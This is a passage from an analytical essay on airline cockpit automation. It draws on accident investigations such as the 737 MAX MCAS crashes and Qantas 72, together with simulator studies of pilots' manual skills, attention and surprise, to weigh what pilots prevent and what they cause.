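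The aircraft slowed below the selected 144 knots at about 750 feet, and 24 seconds later, at 460 feet, the control columns began to shake to warn of an approaching stall. During those 24 seconds, the crew was finishing a landing checklist that the airline's rules required them to complete by 1,000 feet or abandon the approach.

The Board found that the aircraft would still have flown on normally if the pilots had applied full power and lowered the nose at once. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward but was apparently interrupted when the captain took control, and the autothrottle, which was still engaged, drove the levers back to idle. Nine seconds after the stall warning began, one of the pilots pushed them fully forward, but by then the aircraft had stalled, with about 350 feet of height left. The rules had not required captains to practise recovering from a stall warning in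 their recurrent training.

Boeing knew of the hazard by 2004, when its safety review board discussed two flights on which a negative altimeter reading had triggered the same mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After a statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing concluded that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had adequate warnings and time to intervene. That judgement was perhaps reasonable for the average crew, but it relied on the pilots' attention to keep a known fault from causing a crash.

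### The 737 MAX: commands that came back

Boeing made a similar assumption about pilots when it designed the 737 MAX, with far worse results. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months, killing everyone on board. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157.

Both accidents involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that makes the MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose is too high (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). MCAS works only when a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up. If the angle of attack gets too high, MCAS tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

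The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but the original MCAS used only one of them on any flight. According to Keneally (2019), the one used on Lion Air 610 was a replacement whose readings were off by 21 degrees, and nobody had detected the error when fitting it. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began moving the nose down in response to the false reading.

A pilot could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on the control column, which move the stabiliser electrically. Five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS started again if the angle-of-attack reading was still high, and ran for up to about ten seconds at a time. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times. He handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the nose-down movement built up. According to Fortune (2018), the pilots kept the aircraft under control for about ten minutes,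 and in the last seconds were pulling on the column with as much as 100 pounds of force.

Nothing in the cockpit identified MCAS as the source. The captain's column was shaking to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments disagreed. The Indonesian investigators' final report, summarised in KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), calls the system undisclosed because Boeing had not told pilots that it existed.

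The aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew and a third pilot riding in the cockpit. That crew turned off electric power to the stabiliser, flew on to Jakarta and landed. But their entry in the defect log was incomplete, engineers did not fix the problem, and the next crew took off without knowing what the previous crew had faced.

By the time of the Ethiopian accident, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and how to stop it. Ethiopia's preliminary report says the crew cut the power to the stabiliser, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the hand wheel that moves it. The recorder shows electric trim working again shortly before the end of the six-minute flight, followed by one more MCAS command and the final dive.

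In its certification analysis, Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS command as "major", two classes below catastrophic. Creedy reports from the Indonesian findings that the analysis assumed pilots would respond within three seconds, and that Boeing did not test repeated activation. Boeing also did not reproduce the other alarms that a bad sensor would set off. Dana Schulze, the NTSB's director of aviation safety, told HeraldNet that the actual scenario "never got evaluated in the simulator".

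If Boeing had assumed that some crews would lose control, the event would have counted as catastrophic, and the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe would have ruled out relying on one sensor. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the NTSB urged the FAA to make manufacturers consider how every alert a failure can trigger affects the pilots' response. After the accidents, Boeing changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never commands more than a pilot can overcome with the control column.

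### Qantas 72: a crew that recovered

Ten years before the Lion Air crash, the pilots of Qantas flight 72 also faced false nose-down commands. The Airbus A330, with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau described the accident in its final report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

One of the aircraft's three air data units began sending brief, false spikes in several measurements, including the angle of attack. The autopilot disconnected, and contradictory warnings of stall and overspeed sounded. About two minutes later the nose dropped abruptly to 8.4 degrees below the horizon.

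Comparing three sources should have prevented this. When the flight control computers detected a spike, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then went back to the live data, and if a second spike arrived at that moment, they treated it as valid. The envelope protection responded as if the aircraft were about to stall. The investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on this type and the similar A340.

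The captain pulled back on his control stick. At first nothing seemed to happen, but then the aircraft responded, and he levelled it after it had lost 650 feet. A second, smaller drop followed less than three minutes later. People and objects had hit the ceiling, and at least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew did not know the cause and could not rule out a third drop. They flew manually to Learmonth, an airfield on the west coast, and landed about 50 minutes after the first drop.

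The aircraft might have survived the drop without any pilot input, because the false command was brief and came at high altitude. But the autopilot was off, warnings were still sounding, and the automation could not decide to divert or choose where to land. The pilots made those decisions, then flew a manual approach and landing in an aircraft whose protections had twice acted against them.

### How the cases count for and against pilots

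| Flight | Mode or fault | What the crew could see | Time available | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asiana 214 | Autothrottle in HOLD after a pilot's override | The word HOLD, levers at idle, falling speed | 77 seconds from HOLD to impact | 3 dead |
| Turkish 1951 | False height put the autothrottle in landing mode | −8 feet, the word RETARD, falling speed | About 85 seconds from idle power to the stall warning | 9 dead |
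| Lion Air 610 | One false sensor, repeated nose-down commands | Stall warning, conflicting instruments, moving trim | About 10 minutes | 189 dead |
| Ethiopian 302 | As above | As above | 6 minutes in the air | 157 dead |
| Qantas 72 | Spikes in data that the flight computers accepted | Contradictory warnings, sudden drops | Seconds for each drop | 119 or more injured, none killed |

More time did not bring better outcomes in these five cases. The Lion Air crew had minutes to respond, while the Qantas captain had seconds. The crew's ability to correct the problem seems to have mattered more. On Qantas 72, the drop was obvious, the natural response was the right one, and the false command soon ended. The MAX crews could also tell that something was pushing the nose down, but their corrections did not last. On the Asiana and Turkish flights, the correct action was simple, but the crews did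 not realize they needed to take it until very late.

The earlier model compared the accidents pilots avert, Ls, with those they cause, c. Qantas 72 and the Lion Air flight before the fatal one are among the flights pilots helped to save. Turkish 1951 is a failed rescue, because without pilots the automation would also have flown the aircraft into the ground. Asiana 214 looks like an accident that pilots caused, but they were flying the approach themselves because the runway's vertical guidance was out of service. An aircraft that needed that guidance to land automatically would have had to go elsewhere.

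MCAS made the MAX handle as pilots and regulators expected, and it was active only while pilots flew by hand. A pilotless aircraft would not need it in that form. Boeing created HOLD for a similar reason, so that pilots could adjust the thrust without first disconnecting the autothrottle. These hazards arose from the way pilots and automation shared control. Designers could remove them by taking the pilot out or by improving how control is shared, and Boeing's changes to MCAS did the latter. The accidents are therefore weaker evidence for pilotless aircraft than the death toll suggests, but they are equally poor evidence that a crew can be relied on to correct a design fault.

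### What investigation reports cannot settle

Investigators know how a flight ended, so the decisive clue stands out more to them than it did to the crew. The Asiana crew should have abandoned their approach at 500 feet. But the NTSB cites industry figures showing that crews continue about 97% of unstable approaches to a landing, so crews often make the same decision on flights that nobody investigates. The Dutch Safety Board observed that each factor in the Turkish Airlines accident occurs somewhere in the world every day.

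Looking only at accidents also distorts the picture, because it leaves out crews who had similar problems and landed safely. Two other Turkish Airlines crews had comparable altimeter problems shortly before the accident, but landed safely and did not report them because the fault could not be reproduced on the ground. British investigators looked for such hidden cases after a 737's autothrottle disconnected unnoticed in 2007 and the crew recovered with nobody hurt. In data from more than 2,300 flights, they found that on 2.5%, or nearly 60 flights, an autothrottle warning had lasted over nine seconds, a sign that the pilots had missed it, according to Claims Journal's *Asiana Crash Pilot Set Throttles He Didn’t Understand to Idle* (2013). These flights are evidence that some crews monitored the automation poorly, and that poor monitoring seldom leads to a crash.

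Official findings can also be contested, and how much responsibility they assign to the pilots depends partly on who writes them. Wikipedia's *Turkish Airlines Flight 1951* cites a 2020 New York Times investigation that claimed the Dutch report left out or played down criticism of Boeing under American pressure. On Ethiopian 302, the NTSB publicly disputed parts of the final report that Ethiopia issued in 2022. The NTSB argued that an object, probably a bird, had struck the sensor, while the Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault. It also argued that the report gave too little attention to the crew's performance.

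Investigators also cannot repeat a flight with other pilots to find out whether most crews would have coped. The closest they have is the two Lion Air flights, in which the same aircraft had the same fault on consecutive trips. The first crew landed and the second crashed, but the first had an extra pilot in the cockpit, and one pair of flights is not enough to tell whether that was the reason.

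## Simulator experiments on attention and flying skill

In a simulator, researchers can give every pilot the same failure. Their experiments bear on s in the earlier model, the chance that pilots save a flight the automation cannot. They also test Bainbridge's prediction that people who mostly watch a system lose the skills they need to take it over. So far the prediction has held up better for the thinking that flying requires than for handling the controls.

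### Sixteen pilots without their automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working airline pilots through about five hours of tests in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, almost three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. All had trained thoroughly on basic instruments early in their careers. Eleven said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on to stay sharp, but only two ever switched both off. None practised navigating without the computer. A 747 pilot working for the researchers sat in the other seat and carried out routine tasks on request, but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

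To test hand-eye skills, the researchers had the pilots follow a programmed route in three ways:

- with the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle all on;
- by hand, following the flight director, with the autothrottle on;
- by hand with no autopilot or flight director, which pilots call flying on raw data.

An error meant straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or drifting far enough off course to push the course needle to the end of its scale. During the arrival, pilots missed 4 of 48 speed assignments with full automation, 11 of 48 with the flight director and 7 of 48 with raw data. Neither the level of automation nor recent practice made a statistically significant difference during the arrival or the approach.

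Pilots did worse on the missed approach, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. They missed 12 of 32 speed assignments on raw data, against 2 of 32 with the flight director. Those counts come from the paper's table; its text reverses the two conditions, and the reported odds ratio of 9.0 fits either version. The table is more likely to be right, because Casner and colleagues recommend more practice on raw data and doubt that following a flight director keeps a pilot's instrument scan sharp. They described hand-eye skills as largely intact but a little rusty. That seems fair for the arrival and approach, but it understates the problem in the busy climb of the missed approach, where pilots on raw data missed more than a third of their speed assignments.

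The pilots then flew an arrival, approach and missed approach without the flight management computer, using the older method of tuning one radio beacon after another. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the first beacon correctly, and 15 found their way to it, so they still knew how to work the equipment. But they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven misidentified the point where they had to abandon the approach, three went below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

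Airline crews seldom have to navigate this way, so the result is weak evidence about routine risk. But pilots serving as the fallback must be able to work out the aircraft's position and plan the next step in many kinds of failure, and this kind has become more plausible as GPS jamming and spoofing have increased since 2014.

In the last part of the experiment, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments and then introduced three faults. For the first two, correct readings were available elsewhere in the cockpit. The third, a blockage, made every airspeed reading wrong.

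| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Result | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 strayed from their altitude | 13 |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 | 10 | 6 strayed from their heading | 9 |
| All airspeeds false | 16 | 15 | 15 reached the stall warning | 15 |

The pilots were good at noticing that something was odd, but less good at acting on it in time. All five who did not look at another altimeter strayed from their altitude. When shown false airspeeds, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the wrong reading until the stall warning began. Fourteen correctly lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Eight pilots had no more than two stall warnings before they resolved the problem, and the other eight had between 4 and 13.

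The 15 of 16 pilots who reached the stall warning would not necessarily have crashed, because the warning comes before the stall and nearly all the pilots eventually worked out what had happened. They also had no alerting system, and their colleague had been told not to help, so the test was closer to flying alone than to normal airline work. European researchers have since used simulators to study reduced crews directly. Today's autopilots would also have had no valid airspeed to fly by, so the result is not evidence in favour of automation. Still, 16 pilots are enough to show that the problem is common. If they were typical, probably between 70% and nearly 100% of pilots would reach the warning in this test.

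### Wandering thoughts and missed failures

About every two minutes, except during the instrument failures, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something unrelated. On full automation, 20% of the answers were "unrelated". The figure fell to 11.7% when pilots flew by hand with the flight director and to 6.9% on raw data. Taking away the flight management computer also cut unrelated thoughts, from 20% to 5%.

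*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that a companion study from the same simulator sessions found pilots' minds sometimes wandering in uneventful periods. Designers had expected automation to give pilots more time to think ahead. A pilot who thinks about something else for a fifth of a quiet cruise is not necessarily unsafe, and Casner and colleagues found no link between mind wandering and errors in hand flying. In the harder mental work, however, pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match) and had more stall warnings when the airspeed readings were false (0.76).

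Casner and colleagues suspect that some pilots fall into a habit of letting the computer navigate without following along, and that their own navigation skills then fade. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the researchers observed each pilot only once and had no record of how that pilot had monitored the automation over the years. Less able pilots might have both let their minds wander more and made more mistakes. With 16 pilots, a measured correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8. A better test would have some pilots actively follow the computer's work for several months, then compare them with colleagues who carried on as before.

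Such coaching may not work. Casner and colleagues themselves question whether people can get much better at monitoring a system that seldom fails. According to *Human Factors of Automation In The Airline Cockpit*, the industry does little to train monitoring and has never explored using less automation to keep pilots' workload at a target level.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some people and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

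After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its misses than people using automation whose reliability changed. This comparison doesn't show that high reliability alone causes complacency. Predictability seems to matter too, and an airliner's autopilot is highly predictable.

When the same researchers removed the steering and fuel tasks, people detected failures very efficiently regardless of how reliable the automation was. This seems to conflict with the finding that pilots' minds wander most when the automation leaves them least to do. The results probably differ because the sessions lasted only half an hour and included enough failures to measure detection, so no condition resembled a long, uneventful flight. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners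 and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Recent practice and hand flying

Casner and colleagues had no earlier measurements of their pilots, so they could show which skills were weak but not how much anyone had lost. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer did measure loss in a classic 1971 experiment. As Casner and colleagues recount it, they trained pilots to proficiency in instrument flying, then tested them again after four months without any flying. Hand-eye skills survived surprisingly well if the pilots had learned them thoroughly, but their ability to recall procedures, picture the aircraft's position, do mental arithmetic and recognise abnormal situations had all deteriorated significantly.

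Unlike pilots who stop flying for four months, airline pilots fly several hundred hours a year, with the automation doing most of the handling. This might preserve their skills better than a complete break would, but the benefit might be small if they stop paying attention to what the automation does.

Other researchers are less reassuring about hand flying. In Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues' *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (2014), a European airline rostered 57 of its Airbus pilots for a night-time simulator session. All but two took part because their schedule told them to. This matters because confident, skilled pilots may be more likely to volunteer. The researchers chose two groups at opposite extremes:

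| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 27 | 30 |
| Average age | 50 | 30 |
| Average flight hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Landings flown in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Years since flight school | 24.6 | 4.5 |
| Outside licensing limits in the test | 7 | 2 |

Each pilot flew an approach to Munich, abandoned it and came round again. The researchers then disabled the autopilot and flight director, so the pilot had to follow the landing beams by hand using raw data. Pilots failed if they strayed from either beam by more than one "dot" on the display, the limit in their licence tests. Seven captains and two first officers failed, nearly one pilot in six.

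The failure counts alone are not conclusive, because if the two groups were equally skilled, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 7% of the time. The overall measure of how far pilots strayed is more convincing because it uses the whole approach, not just its worst moment. On that measure, the captains' error was more than twice the first officers' for both beams.

The difference is harder to attribute to practice. The captains were 20 years older and flew the A340, which is more than four times as heavy as the first officers' A320. The first officers had also done manual flying exercises in their latest simulator training, while the captains had worked more on command decisions. Haslbeck and colleagues acknowledge that age and experience are mixed up with practice in any comparison of this kind. They reply that the licensing limits are the same for everyone, and that Airbus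 gives the two types similar cockpits and similar rates of response to the controls. These similarities justify holding both groups to one standard, but they don't separate the effect of practice from the effects of age, experience, aircraft type and recent training.

Earlier work suggests that practice is the most likely explanation. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, Ebbatson (2009) found that manual performance depended more on how much pilots had flown by hand in the previous few weeks than on their career hours. Ebbatson expected the effect to be stronger among long-haul pilots. Veillette (1995) found that pilots used to automation deviated more from the ideal path. Gillen (2008) found that pilots rated their skills higher than their performance justified and flew below certification standards. Confident pilots may therefore see no reason to practise.

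The two simulator studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. On raw-data approaches, 2 of Casner's 16 pilots (about 13%) strayed too far from the vertical guidance, as did 8 of Haslbeck's 57 (14%). However, Casner and colleagues counted only full-scale deviations, which are usually about twice as large as Haslbeck's limit of one dot. With so few pilots, neither percentage is precise. Casner's team concluded that the skills had mostly survived, while Haslbeck's emphasized that some active professionals would have failed a licence test. Both descriptions are accurate, because most airline pilots can still fly an approach by hand but a minority can't do it to the standard their licences require.

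None of this gives a reliable rate of decay, although one has begun to circulate. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, proposes a training programme based on a formula for forgetting:

R(t) = R(0) · e^(−λt)

Here R(0) is a pilot's initial skill, R(t) is what remains after time t without practice, and λ sets how fast it fades. Leonidov credits Casner and colleagues with finding that cognitive skills decline about 30% in four months. That would make λ about 0.09 per month, and skill would drop to 80% of its starting level, Leonidov's minimum, after two and a half months. But their 2014 paper reports no such decline, and they could not have measured one because they tested their pilots only once. The four-month interval is from the 1971 experiment.

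The experiments suggest that the mental skills needed for instrument flying can fade noticeably within four months without practice. Control skills last longer, though how precisely pilots use them still varies with their flying over the past few weeks. The evidence is not precise enough to set a training interval to the nearest month.

### Familiar emergencies and surprising ones

Airlines regularly test their pilots in simulators, and the pilots nearly always pass. Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, suspected that these tests were too predictable to show much. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, 2015) describes their experiment. Eighteen working 747 pilots first faced emergencies presented just as in their training, and all of them responded correctly. When the researchers presented the same emergencies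 in unfamiliar circumstances, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

According to Geven, pilots don't practise recognising an emergency in the many forms it can take during routine drills. When the instructor has announced an engine failure, the pilot only has to remember how to respond, but on a real flight somebody first has to realise that an engine has failed.

The experiment could not separate the effect of unfamiliar signs from that of being caught off guard. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, isolated the second effect by giving 20 airline pilots the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without. They distinguish surprise, a mismatch between events and expectations, from startle, a bodily reaction to something sudden or threatening; either can occur without the other.

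The pilots began with a briefing on stall recovery and practised eight recoveries from stalls and unusual attitudes. For the expected stall, the researchers told them it would happen as they passed a landmark. For the surprise stall, the researchers said the next part of the session was about illusions of motion, and asked each pilot to rate any sickness on a scale mounted beside the thrust levers. While the pilot looked down, a sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first and half had the expected stall first, so that practice on one would not distort the comparison.

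| Step in the recovery procedure | Pilots who met it when warned | Pilots who met it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the autothrottle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose before making large roll or rudder inputs | 16 | 6 |
| Lower the nose enough, and for long enough, to end the stall warning | 10 | 5 |
| Use trim to help keep the nose down | 9 | 3 |

When surprised, 14 of the 20 pilots met fewer of the criteria than when warned, and none met more. One pilot said he "had to think for a moment and regain control". The pilots also took about twice as long to react when surprised (4.1 seconds, compared with 2.0), although part of that delay must be because the researchers had drawn the pilots' eyes away from the displays.

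Even so, every pilot recovered from both stalls, and none came close to the aircraft's critical limits. Pilots lost an average of 186 feet more height when surprised. That would hardly matter in cruise, but the Turkish Airlines 737 near Amsterdam stalled with only about 350 feet of height left. Surprise worsened the pilots' technique much more than the outcome, so counting procedural errors probably exaggerates how often a crew would lose the aircraft, at least when it has height to spare.

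The experiment may also overstate how well pilots would perform on a real flight. Its pilots had practised stalls shortly before, while an airline pilot may not have done so for months. They were in no physical danger in the simulator, and they reported no more anxiety when surprised than when warned. Landman and colleagues point out that severe stress on a real flight could make performance much worse. However, many of their pilots missed steps even when they knew the stall was coming, so the practice had not made them fully proficient, and surprise might affect better-trained pilots less.

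Most of these experiments share that problem. Pilots in a research simulator know they are being tested and expect something to go wrong, even if they don't know which failure is coming. They have little reason to expect a failure on an ordinary flight, so the measured reaction times are likely to be too short. Other features of the experiments have the opposite effect, such as disabled warnings, silent colleagues and failures chosen because they are hard. No correction factor can convert these results into a value of s for airline flying.

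### Whether training brings the skills back

More practice should improve pilots' hand flying. Ebbatson's results suggest this, and the captains in Haslbeck's study had few chances to practise, with a landing about every nine days. But it is not proven, because none of these studies gave extra practice to some of the pilots whose skills had slipped and later compared them with the others. Extra landings would also do little for the skills that seem to fade fastest, such as working out which of two altimeters is wrong, because a pilot can fly a good approach every week without ever having to use them.

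For failures like that, the kind of practice seems to matter more than the amount. In the NASA experiment, pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings in airline training did no better with the three faults than those who did not. Casner and colleagues think the training may have covered only a few familiar failures. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* recommends varied, unexpected scenarios instead.

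Practising varied, unannounced failures has worked well in at least one small trial. Researchers at Delft University of Technology had 20 airline pilots practise engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft. Ten pilots repeated failures they knew were coming, while the other ten faced a changing mixture without being told which to expect. When both groups were then given a new combination of failures, nine of the ten pilots in the varied group landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the predictable group. The difference is large even for a trial this small, but the test came soon after the practice and used an unfamiliar type of aircraft, so nobody knows whether the advantage would last until the next training session.

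How pilots practise stalls may also matter. Landman (2023) compared two groups of pilots. The first group flew the simulator into a stall themselves and felt it develop, while the second started with the simulator frozen in a stall and had to recover at once. In a later surprise test, the first group pushed the nose down less aggressively but felt more time pressure. They also recognised the signs of a stall slightly better, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Landman considers the first group's method beneficial on the whole, but it is awkward for airlines because pilots have to sit through warnings that they would normally obey immediately.

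Pilots can also be taught how to handle the surprise itself. The Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and the Dutch airline KLM developed a short routine for pilots to use after an unexpected event, and tried it on 40 KLM pilots for NLR's *Startle Effect Management* (2018). Those who applied it were better at collecting information before acting. Classroom teaching with simulator coaching worked better than classroom teaching alone, and the course fitted into a normal training slot. NLR concluded that pilots would need more repetition for the routine to stay effective. The pilots were volunteers, and KLM helped design the routine and supplied the scale for judging their behaviour, so an independent trial with rostered pilots would be a fairer test.

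The Flight Safety Foundation describes a similar idea in which crews call out a fixed series of steps: pitch to the horizon, power to 80%, wings level, then analyse the problem and decide. In one test scenario, an iced-up airspeed system shut off the automation in cruise. The first three steps give the crew time to understand the fault, but they help much less when the automation stays on and nobody has noticed a problem, as on the Asiana flight.

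The research is thin for a question this important. In their FAA-funded review, *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) could not carry out a formal meta-analysis, which statistically pools results from many studies. They also predict that unexpected events will become rarer and less alike as automation improves, so fixed drills would cover a shrinking share of them.

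## What records of ordinary flights show pilots preventing and causing

Simulator studies test pilots on emergencies that researchers have chosen. Researchers need records of real flights to learn how often airline crews face such emergencies and how often they cause them. Many records exist, but nobody designed them to measure whether pilots make flying safer.

### What each kind of record counts

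The line operations safety audit (LOSA) is the closest look at ordinary flying. A trained observer sits in the cockpit on a random sample of an airline's flights and records threats (anything that adds difficulty or may reduce safety margins), the crew's errors, and how the crew handles both. Many airlines also download flight recorder data and search it for signs of trouble, such as an approach flown too fast. Pilots file voluntary reports, in the United States often to their airline or to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Official investigators examine accidents and some serious incidents.

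| Record | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Observers in the cockpit | Threats, errors and good responses on sampled flights | Events too rare for the sample, and how crews behave when nobody is watching |
| Recorded flight data | What the aircraft did, second by second, on a great many flights | Why the crew did it |
| Voluntary reports | Pilots' own accounts of what they intended and decided | Events nobody reports, and so the true frequency of any event |
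| Accident investigations | The worst outcomes, in detail | Flights that crews saved, and often the intentions of people who died |

Accident statistics leave out some disasters, such as the 2015 Germanwings crash, which IATA excluded from that year's figures because a pilot had caused it deliberately.

Observing flights is the best way to learn what pilots do day to day, but no audit covers enough flights to measure how often rare disasters happen. One of the largest collections of observations covers 9,155 flights. At the recent rate of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, a sample of that size has about a 1 in 600 chance of including a fatal accident.

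### What the 2013 working group found

The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) is the broadest attempt to combine these records. An FAA advisory committee (PARC) and an American safety partnership of government and industry (CAST) set up the working group to study how pilots manage the flight path with modern automation. Its members came from regulators, manufacturers, airlines, a pilots' union and universities, and included Sarter and Woods, who had studied automation surprises in the 1990s.

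The group reviewed 26 accidents and 20 major incidents worldwide, all since 1996, and 734 voluntary reports that Americans filed between 2001 and 2007. Major incidents here are events that investigators formally examined but that did not qualify as accidents. The group also had summary results from the 9,155 observed flights and more than 2,200 observers' narratives about crews who used automation notably well or badly. It interviewed eleven operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation. It could not get broad access to recorded flight data or to the voluntary reports that airlines hold. Some airlines had become reluctant to share those reports after such reports were used in a civil lawsuit.

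Observers noted an aircraft malfunction as a threat on 20% of normal flights. Malfunctions figured in more than half of the major incidents but only 15% of the accidents, or about four of the 26. The group treats the major incidents as cases in which pilots kept a malfunction from becoming something worse. That is probably right, but the incidents were almost bound to fit that description, since a malfunction that destroyed the aircraft would have counted as an accident. The drop from 20% to 15% doesn't show that malfunctions are harmless, because observers record any malfunction the crew has to deal with, while investigators list only those that contributed to the accident.

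Malfunctions are a small part of what crews adapt to. Only one in ten observed flights ended as the crew had originally planned and entered it in the flight management computer. Observers recorded bad weather as a threat on almost 60% of flights, but their category covers everything from thunderstorms to poor visibility and does not grade severity. Pilots regularly had to switch to simpler modes because the computer could not easily do what controllers asked. One operator reported that crews could not correctly program one type of computer to follow a routine instruction to reach a given height by a given point. The entry looked right at a glance, but the computer then gave the wrong guidance.

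An automatic system might handle many of these changes, especially if controllers sent instructions in a form it could use. The figures therefore measure how much work pilots do to keep flights on a workable plan, not how many of those flights would have been in danger without it.

The same records also contain a good deal of evidence of pilot error. Investigators had identified manual handling errors and poor coordination between the pilots each in more than 60% of the 26 accidents, and mode selection errors in 27% (seven accidents). In roughly a quarter, pilots were overconfident in the automation. These percentages don't apply to accidents in general, because the group chose accidents relevant to its subject and 26 is a small number.

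Pilots made similar errors on ordinary flights, but these seldom did harm. Observers found that crews often skipped or rushed their cross-checks of data entries, and that this rarely affected the flight path. *Human Factors of Automation In The Airline Cockpit* attributes aviation's tolerance of error to its many redundancies (a second pilot, alarms, controllers and the automation itself), to wide margins and time to react, and to luck. Because of this tolerance, a count of pilots' errors is a poor measure of how many accidents they cause, and crews get little feedback when they neglect a check. One operator called the result a "lack of suspicion" and was trying to correct it through training.

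Crews also look less capable in manoeuvres they seldom fly. Few observed crews abandoned an unstable approach, and 98% of the climbs away broke some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. This agrees with the NASA simulator results on missed approaches. By contrast, 87% of unstable approaches ended in a landing within all limits, though the percentages don't show whether this was due to skill or luck.

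Calling out and confirming each mode did not fully protect pilots from mode confusion. The crews who avoided it worked out in advance what the automation would do and told each other in more detail than the procedures required. Airlines could teach this skill, but they would seldom learn of it from accident reports.

### Counting what goes right

The working group wanted to know which habits of good crews an airline should protect when it changes its training. It found only one source, the cockpit observations, that deliberately recorded these habits. Investigators mostly described what had gone wrong, even when a crew had saved the aircraft.

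Aviation collects huge amounts of data on failures and very little on the behaviour that produces routine safe flights. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) took up this gap for NASA in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*. Because of this gap, designers and managers base decisions on what a companion abstract, *A Data-Driven Approach to Recognizing and Understanding Human Contributions to Aviation Safety*, calls a small and unrepresentative sample. Holbrook and colleagues see a risk in using that sample to justify reducing the pilot's role, because designers who have no record of what pilots contribute will not know what a replacement has to do. In a talk, *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook (2019) added that the data people have affect which problems they see, which in turn affects which data they collect.

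This work mainly covers what to measure and how, and doesn't estimate how many accidents pilots prevent. Holbrook, Mumaw, Feldman and others have since looked for protective behaviour in cockpit observations and pilots' voluntary reports. Their papers are collected in *ISAP 2021 Proceedings* (2021), from a symposium on aviation psychology.

A fair comparison of the accidents pilots prevent and cause would count only the malfunctions that would have ended in an accident without a pilot. If crews met a malfunction on 20% of the flights in IATA's 2025 figures, and human error played a part in 80% of the accidents, crews handled nearly 190,000 malfunctions for every accident involving human error. But the 20% includes faults that a short checklist resolves, and an automatic system could run many of those checklists.

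### Two rescues

Investigators have come close to establishing that for a few flights. US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320, hit a flock of geese shortly after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport on 15 January 2009. Both engines lost almost all their thrust below 3,000 feet. About three and a half minutes later the captain landed the aircraft on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

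The working group notes that the NTSB credited the A320's automated angle-of-attack protection with a positive role. An autopilot could also have held a steady gliding speed. But no automated system on board could choose where to land without engines, and no database listed the river as an option. The captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine in the tail that generates electricity, long before the checklist called for it. The crew completed only about a third of that checklist, which Airbus had written for a failure at high altitude.

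The NTSB concluded that ditching gave the best chance of survival. In its simulator tests, pilots who turned back the moment the engines failed reached a runway in 8 of 15 attempts. In the one attempt with a 35-second delay for recognising the problem and choosing a course, the aircraft did not reach a runway. The captain's choice was right for a crew that needed time to think. No airliner in 2009 had a computer that could recognise the failure and work out its gliding range in a second or two. Such a computer might have been able to turn back and land, though an attempt that fell short would have ended in a densely populated city.

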